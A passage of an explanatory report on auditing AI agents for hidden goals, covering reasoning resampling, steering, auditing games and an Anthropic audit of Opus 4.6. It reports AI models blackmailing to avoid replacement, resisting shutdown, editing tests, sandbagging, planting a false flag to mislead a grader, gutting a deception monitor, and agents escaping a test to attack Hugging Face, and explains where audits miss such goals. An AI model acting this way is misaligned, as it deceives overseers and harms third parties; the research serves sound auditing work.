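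Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma once had to look up information about a channel on the streaming site Twitch, although the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had been closer to the right answer when it had only the transcript.

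Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the suggested cause. In every case, the models named that cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a good list of guesses is easy to get and that choosing among them is the hard part.

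The researchers acknowledge several limits. They excluded methods that change activations, because these would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score. The activations may contain the causes but require better tools or questions to extract them, or finding the causes may require access to the weights. The most important limit is that every behaviour in the test had a cause that could be removed from the prompt. Internal tools are most valuable when no such edit is possible, such as when a model may have acted on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested.

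The result is therefore a strong reason for the shop's developer to edit the comment and count the outcomes rather than ask an oracle what the comment did. It is weaker evidence about goals, because nobody can delete a goal built in by training the way they can delete a phrase. The three tools have done better at detecting quirks that researchers planted by narrow training, which are often revealed by a concept that doesn't belong in the text.

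Asking an agent why it acted is not an obvious shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so there was no evidence that models have special knowledge of what causes their own behaviour. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Watson* that asking an agent for its reasons before it acts can also change what it does.

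### Which sentence made the difference?

The thing to change can also be a sentence in the agent's own reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut off a chain of thought just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only continuations where the replacement sentence had a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal nothing. The importance of the sentence is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

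importance = Σ *p*′(*a*) ln(*p*′(*a*) ÷ *p*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a* with the sentence, and *p*′(*a*) is the probability with a different one. Suppose the shop's agent edits the test 95 per cent of the time after writing "I will change the test to match", and 40 per cent of the time after writing something else. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.40 ÷ 0.95) + 0.6 ln(0.60 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.14, compared with 0 for a sentence that made no difference.

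One of the researchers' problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until it decided in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the study, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than calculations. The study covered only ten maths problems, and its main results came from one model with 14 billion weights.

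The same approach can test whether a stated motive affects behaviour. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied four models in a scenario where an AI facing replacement can blackmail an employee. The models sometimes wrote sentences that look like confessions, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Models often return to an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. The researchers concluded that the sentences about survival were mostly rationalisation after the fact.

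That conclusion is reasonable for the sentences, but it doesn't rule out the motive as a cause. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned, and moved it to a prompt without the hint. The more of this reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. A desire to survive could similarly influence the plans throughout without the agent ever stating it.

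They also found that sentences they wrote or took from other contexts changed the models' decisions much less than sentences the models had produced at that point. The models often ignored or soon overrode the inserted text. If the shop's developer wants to see what happens when the agent doubts its plan, she should resample until the agent expresses doubt rather than type the doubt in herself. This would require access to the agent's full reasoning.

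### Changing activations directly

With white-box access, the model's developer can change the activations instead of the text. Activation patching copies activations from one run into the same place in another. For example, the developer could save the activations from the run with the corrected comment and insert them where the agent reads the old comment. If the agent then stops editing the test, those activations carry the information that made the difference. Patching can locate a cause inside the model after a replay has found it in the text.

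Steering adds a pattern to the activations as the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the pattern, and *α* sets its strength and direction. In the imaginary three-neuron model, the activations before the edit were (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), and the probe for test gaming had weights (0.6, 0.0, 0.4). Subtracting half of those weights gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which lowers the probe's score from 0.60 to 0.34, below its threshold of 0.48. The subtraction guarantees a lower score, so the developer needs to measure whether the agent now edits the test less often, and whether that drop is larger than the drop after a random change of the same size. Without that comparison, the developer might only have shown that disturbing a model changes its behaviour.

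Bogdan and colleagues changed the model's internal processing in a different way, by blocking all attention to one sentence. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The researchers then measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This revealed direct links, such as one between an early wrong answer and a later sentence that explained the mistake. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods measure partly different things, since resampling also includes indirect effects. The researchers acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a state it would never normally be in, which is also a risk with patching and steering.

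As in the maze experiments, a change in behaviour could also come from a changed belief rather than a changed goal. If steering makes the shop's agent stop hiding faults, it may only have weakened the agent's belief that someone will review the work.

### Replays for the edited test

Replaying a scenario with a changed prompt can provide evidence about what caused an action without settling the question. For example, researchers had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with attempts to shut it down before it finished a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, and concludes that the model had been trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The result is consistent with a misunderstanding, but a clear order could also override a weak desire to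 keep running. The instruction's placement also matters. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

The shop's developer therefore needs changes that a mistaken agent, a score-seeking agent and an agent with a lasting goal would each respond to differently. Training has taught the score-seeking agent to get tests to pass by any available route. The third agent's lasting goal is to have people accept its work. Each replay below starts just after the tests fail, so the agent already knows that the program charges £4.99 on a £50 order.

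| Change | Mistake | Score-seeking | Goal of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct the comment | Repairs the program | Repairs the program if that is as easy as editing the test | Repairs the program if that is as easy as editing the test |
| B. Correct the comment and prevent changes to the program | Reports that it can't fix the fault | Edits the test | Edits the test if it expects nobody to object |
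| C. As in B, but withdraw the tests and ask for a report that a person will use to approve the work | Reports the fault | Reports the fault | Often leaves the fault out |
| D. As in C, but say that the report is for the archive and nobody will review it | Reports the fault | Reports the fault | Reports the fault more often than in C |

Replay A could easily mislead her. If the edits disappear, the comment helped cause them, but an agent that wants a pass by any route may have taken the honest one because it was now just as easy. Replay B removes that route. If edits are still rare, the original edit was probably a mistake, and correcting the comment is enough. If the edits return, the agent is changing a test it has good reason to think is right, so confusion about the policy no longer explains the edits well.

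Replays C and D distinguish between the other two explanations. No score is at stake in either one. Suppose the agent leaves the fault out of 40 of 100 reports in C and 8 of 100 in D. The difference is 32 percentage points, give or take 11, so the expected review must be affecting what the agent reports. If omissions are rare in both, score-seeking is the better explanation. If they are equally common in both, the agent may just write careless reports.

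She should run 100 continuations with nothing changed and another 100 with an irrelevant message about as long as the new instructions in C and D. If the irrelevant message also changes the agent's behaviour, she can't attribute the other differences to the review. She should also check whether the agent's reasoning mentions suspecting a test, since a program that the agent can't alter may look contrived.

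This would establish a cause only at one point in one run. A lasting goal should also affect other kinds of work, so she would remove the memory files and repeat C and D from saved points in tasks such as answering a complaint or comparing suppliers. If the difference persists, the evidence for a goal is much stronger. If it appears only in reports about code, the agent has a narrower tendency. If it disappears with the memory files, the cause was in the agent's notes, which she can delete without retraining anything.

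## Do the tools find goals that researchers have planted?

Even if the shop's developer ran every replay, she couldn't confirm her conclusion, because she has nothing to check it against. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can score the investigation and compare tools.

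### A model that seeks high scores

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The goal they planted in their model, getting high scores from reward models, is much like the one the shop's developer suspects. Reward models score another model's answers during training in place of human raters. They have biases, and a model with information about those biases can exploit them to get high scores, whether or not its answers help the user.

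Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They followed the same three stages as Marks and colleagues, with a simpler method for the second:

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimals, film recommendations and encouragement to vote.
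2. They gave it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the ones that exploited more biases. They left five biases out of this stage.
3. They had Claude interrogate the model, and trained it to prefer answers that concealed its objective.

The finished model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which it had read about but never been trained to exploit. A collection of separate habits would not explain this behaviour, so the model is a better stand-in for a model with a goal than most model organisms are.

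In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis, gave an efficiency figure both as a percentage and as odds, and recommended documentaries. The user asked whether its training had caused this. The version from before the third stage replied that reward models were biased towards such things. The final version said that it found odds helpful and that the documentaries were valuable suggestions.

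Three of the four teams in the original game identified the goal. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that one successful technique was to look at which sparse-autoencoder features were active. Marks and colleagues also found that the model sometimes revealed information about the biases when it wasn't speaking as the assistant. It did so in 1.2 per cent of samples when writing the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when continuing a text about "the assistant". Both techniques failed almost completely on the replicated model, so a modest change in how researchers train a model to conceal its goal can stop a technique from working.

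The replication also shows that features can be hard to interpret. One feature was active when the model added decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and when it read the invented documents, so it looks like a shared cause of these behaviours. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an investigator who relied on its usual meaning could have passed over it. The researchers did not run a game with the replicated model and are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the goal. The investigators in the original game had an advantage because their autoencoder had learned its features partly from the invented documents.

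### Agents as investigators

Human investigators can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can take their place by chatting with the model, using interpretability tools and searching the training data. In one run, the agent found internal evidence suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

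The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The agent needed both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data to succeed. These rates may not be representative, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. An outside auditor would also often have no training data to search.

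*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, again based on Llama 3.3 70B. It covered 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that contain the expected test answers when a problem is impossible. Four models were trained for each behaviour, two on invented documents about a model that behaves this way and two on example conversations. One model in each pair then had milder training against confessing, and the other had stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions.

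The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It wrote 25,000 tokens of investigation and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a separate model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. A helper model writes many varied openings, and the model under investigation continues each one as ordinary text, outside the chat format. The success rate was 53.2 per cent with a similar helper that made the model write user messages, and 51.6 per cent with one that made it begin its answers with chosen words.

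Five white-box tools were also available: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

| | Learned from documents | Learned from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Milder training against confession | +6.7 | Little change |
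| Stronger training against confession | −3.5 | −3.8 |

The 58 per cent figure also depends heavily on the training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may well write similar text when it continues a passage. The method helped much less with models that had learned from conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when they also had the stronger training against confession. In that hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. If a real goal comes from reinforcement learning, there may be no documents about it for the model to reproduce.

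### When good evidence doesn't help

Before giving the tools to the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tools' output contained useful information. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never called it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

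Tools could also distract the agent. One type of steering was meant to make the model more honest, but the steered model often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in many invented scenarios. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own and missed behaviours that the chat-only agent normally found.

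The failure most relevant to the shop's developer involved the models that wrote the expected answers into their programs. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the behaviour. On a model that was biased against regulating AI, features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about specific policies. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone, 14 using an activation oracle and 15 using a black-box tool.

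Some of the gap may come from using a small model as the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a human who relies on summaries can lose evidence in the same way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, then a report and average scores for each model.

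The sabotage in these conversations was sometimes blatant. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception, emptied the program's lists of warning signs so that it would detect nothing. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". The automated report still exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged individual conversations, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed other erratic misbehaviour. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. He was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur and gave each benign model less than a 50 per cent chance of being one.

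This is good evidence that such an audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade the audit, and they say subtler or concealed sabotage would be a harder test.

### When a model won't explain itself

If a model explains itself honestly, an investigator may not need to look inside it. A fair test of white-box tools therefore has to control how well the model explains itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small models. Each makes a yes-or-no decision from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

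A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions. Another third learned only to answer yes or no. The rest learned to give a false reason based on facts that the rule doesn't use, such as whether the user was authorised.

GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, in some trials with the output of one tool, and wrote a guess at the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

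| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No reason given | True reason given | False reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they gave false reasons, the investigator did slightly worse with the explanation than without it. Only gradient-based methods reliably helped when explanations were false or absent, adding about 3 to 5 points.

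A gradient measures how much a tiny change to the input would change the output. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and *e*ᵢ the numbers that represent token *i* when it enters the model. The importance of a fact is then

importance = Σ ‖∂Δ ⁄ ∂*e*ᵢ‖,

with the sum covering the tokens that state the fact. If a small change to "logging is off" would greatly alter Δ, logging probably matters to the decision. Relevance patching is a related method that scores each fact's relevance to the output.

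To see why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed why their scores varied from one fact to another. Whether the hidden rule used a fact explained about 56 per cent of the variation for relevance patching, but only 2 per cent for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, and it would list "logging" whether or not logging affected the decision. The internal tools in the CHIVE experiments had the same weakness. Gradients did better here, probably because calculating the effect of a small change is much more like running a replay than reading a description.

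A gain of 3 to 5 points is small. When the models gave false reasons, an ordinary program given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree got 78.5 per cent right, almost as many as relevance patching. So knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as the best white-box tool. When the rule used four facts, every method scored only about 57 to 61 per cent, not far above guessing. Claude Code then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator and gained another 1 or 2 points.

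Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on such simple models are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This is reasonable for tools meant to show how a model reaches a decision, but less convincing for tools that detect unusual concepts, because all ten facts were visible and nothing about the rule would have seemed unusual.

### The same quirk, planted in different ways

If a tool's success depends on how researchers planted a flaw, testing it on one kind of model organism can't show how well it works in general. AuditBench suggests this problem exists, but some of its models showed a given behaviour more strongly than others, and a stronger behaviour may simply be easier to find.

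Szablewski and colleagues removed most of that difference. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each method until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

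The results still varied widely. The training methods did not rank in the same order across all the quirks and tools. The source of the training examples also mattered, as models trained on newly generated conversations about submarines were harder to read than models trained on existing ones. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference, so random variation in training probably does not explain the other differences.

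One of the seven methods was meant to resemble how a real flaw might develop. Most model organisms get their flaw from extra training after the model is finished. With this method, the researchers instead altered some of the data in one stage of the model's original training, so that it learned the quirk along with everything else. The resulting models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering.

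Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model. The researchers trained a fresh model of a different design to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk in these imitators 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained by the original methods. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that most model organisms learn from text written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect. An imitator learns from ordinary-sounding answers and may not acquire those traces.

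They also tried mixing the training examples with unrelated text, which had weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' models. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made two models substantially harder to read, made two substantially easier, and left four about the same.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) offer a partial explanation for these differences. Planting a flaw can damage a model in other ways, and they suspected that this damage affects what the tools find. They re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. Some models that had learned to say only "yes" or "no" produced nothing when asked for a reason.

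The researchers retrained the 80 models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

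However, models that are less damaged by training aren't always easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens showed more bias-related words in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but among models with the gender bias, it showed fewer in those that had kept better conversational ability. These are correlations, and some other feature of the training could affect both the damage and how easy the models are to read.

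### Are real goals easier or harder to find?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones with tools that read activations. Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, and researchers often have the original model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better when they could make that comparison. But their models are at most a thousandth the size of some commercial ones, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for a serious goal in a large agent.

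Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train the model to resist interrogation, which may not happen by accident. They may also train the bad behaviour directly, so the model never has to reason about it. A real agent that hid its abilities might have to plan this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, make this point about their own models, but add that a real agent could adapt to the investigation.

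A lasting goal should affect many kinds of work, so an investigator would have more chances to notice it than a fixation on submarines. But it could also affect behavior only in rare situations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that investigators using black-box methods, including Petri, failed to detect models with a narrow loyalty to a particular party. Detection improved only modestly when the investigators knew whom the models served. A success rate from planted flaws may therefore be too high or too low for real goals, depending on the goal and the tool, and can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

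### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the developer of the shop's agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden goal, then commissions an audit that finds nothing. Let *p* be this initial probability, *d* the chance that the audit detects a goal that is there, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm about a model without one. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden goal is

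*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With AuditBench's best success rate of 58 per cent and no false alarms, this gives

0.10 × 0.42 ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would have a hidden goal. The audit would catch 58 of them and pass the other 42, along with all 900 agents that have none, so 42 of the 942 agents that passed would have a hidden goal. The audit cuts the risk by a little over half, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The result changes a great deal with the choice of figure from AuditBench:

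| Success rate used | Chance of detection | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The assumption of no false alarms is generous. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators had five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team that built the models had given the three benign ones odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. After 160 hours with black-box methods and probes, the investigators classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three benign models and missed one of the two underperforming ones.

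The investigators did somewhat better when they could train the models, but they still got only two of the five right. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer restored its full ability. This sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The game shows that the false-alarm rate can be high, but one game with deliberately misleading models can't establish a general rate.

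False alarms reduce the reliability of warnings more than that of clean results. If the audit wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the agents without a hidden goal, the probability that an agent with a clean audit had a hidden goal would rise only from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent. But most of the audit's warnings (180 of 238) would be wrong, as with judges and probes.

AuditBench gives no estimate of *f*, because every one of its models has a planted behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses. Its success rate isn't quite *d* either, because the agent knew there was something to find and a judge with the right answer picked out the correct guess. A real auditor with ten plausible guesses would have to work out which of them, if any, was true. But a real audit could use a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 and run for much longer, which might raise the detection rate.

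Researchers also selected the 14 behaviours rather than sampling them from the goals that agents develop in training. Several, such as flattery, are closer to habits than goals and show up in ordinary conversation. A different selection would have given a different average, even with the same tools.

A developer also can't assume that repeating the audit will steadily reduce the risk. If each audit had an independent 58 per cent chance of success, a second clean result would lower the risk from 4.5 to 1.9 per cent. But if the audit always caught the same 58 agents and missed the same 42, the second result would change nothing. For some behaviours, AuditBench's results are closer to the second case. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only one of 16 runs on one of the models biased against AI regulation. A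 second audit is therefore more useful if it uses different tools, such as the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, which did better on that model.

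## What have these tools found in real models and incidents?

Nobody has planted a known flaw in a commercial model, so investigators have no right answer to check their conclusions against and must look for corroborating evidence. Even strong evidence of a motive in one task doesn't establish that the model has a goal, because a goal has to predict what the model does in new situations.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of internal tools used on a real model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the company used natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The alignment assessment in the model's system card also covered reward hacking, sabotage and evaluation awareness.

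### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not write down

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, set in an invented company, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations did, including one that read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

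To find out how common such unstated suspicion was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the following for each transcript:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. The autoencoder described the activation at each token.
3. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test.
4. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

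The judge had to distinguish descriptions of the task as a test from descriptions of only its subject or format. For example, it had to count "This is a safety evaluation context" but not a remark about the format of Indian chemistry exams. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. In 10 of them, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness. In seven of those 10, the model never stated a suspicion. Stated suspicion exceeded 5 per cent only in the blackmail test. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the measured rate of awareness was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

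A rate near 5 per cent means little by itself. In 50 of Anthropic's own sessions with its coding agent, the measure flagged two, or 4 per cent, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers use 4 per cent as a rough false-alarm rate, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The rate in Claude.ai conversations suggests that it is towards the low end.

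The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 tokens. Suppose every token had the same independent chance of producing a description that mentions a test. A rate of 26 per cent with 50 tokens would then become

1 − 0.74^(10/50) ≈ 6 per cent with 10 tokens, and

1 − 0.74^(200/50) ≈ 70 per cent with 200 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. A low rate is also poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model stated it. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 could easily miss the sentence where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of the tokens right next to such sentences did not mention it.

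Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should. They compared tests with real use. They also steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt that did not. In all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. The steering check is not fully independent, because the autoencoder may simply have described the pattern the researchers had added.

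The other check changed only the text. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is better evidence, but the autoencoder could still be detecting that a prompt looks like an exam question, whether or not the model infers anything from that.

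Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. A model that rereads the whole conversation may connect clues it had not connected at the time, and a deceptive model could lie.

The results make it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. This belief is not a goal, but it makes good test results weaker evidence about the model's goals. If Opus 4.6 left Kyle alone in a scenario it took to be staged, we can infer less from its restraint about what it would do in a real company. The finding gave Anthropic a useful warning about its tests before release, although it did not identify any harmful tendency. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because only Anthropic has the weights. They can still test the method, since the researchers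 released their training code and autoencoders for several open models.

### Odd behaviour before release

The clearest success of the Opus 4.6 audit concerned language switching, not a goal. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to have been the trigger, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations where the model switched languages, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model wrote in it and rarely referred to other foreign languages.

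The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data had taught it to do this, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Anyone with access to the training data could confirm this without relying on the autoencoder, so the explanation is much better supported than most.

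Another case looked like deception. A user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. It had also been told that the user could not see the tool's output.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked where 491 came from with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model's earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result, which supports that part of the account.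 The claim that the model had not planned to deceive is based on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and the blackmail test shows how easily the autoencoder can miss something.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found a more troubling example. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the variable as a way to mislead it, though it wrote none of this down.

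Here the transcript alone shows that the model broke a rule and added a false label. A careful reader might also guess that the label was meant for a grader, so the autoencoder mainly supported a motive that was already plausible. To test that motive, the developer could replace the grader with a program that ignores labels, tell the model about the change, and rerun the task. If the model stopped adding the false label, the evidence for the motive would be much stronger, but only for this task. A model that had learned to satisfy graders by any available means would behave the same way as one that wanted to deceive people more generally.

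Anthropic has described at least one similar case. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes an agent that widened a confidence interval, the range of error around an estimate, to make a cheated solution "look plausible" to a human reviewer. The same report counts deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. On tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, at least 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating. The report attributes this to reinforcement learning that rewards results rather than honest effort. If that is right, similar cases across many tasks could come from a broad habit of making work look successful, which is close to the goal of winning acceptance that the shop's developer suspects. Telling the two apart would require tasks with no score or approval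 at stake.

In the language and tool cases, researchers noticed the odd behaviour first and then used the autoencoder to explain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried the method on a model organism with a planted goal of exploiting reward models. Investigators with the autoencoder more often identified the goal behind the model's odd habits, even without access to its training data, but they did not find significantly more of the habits.

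### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string of text called the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

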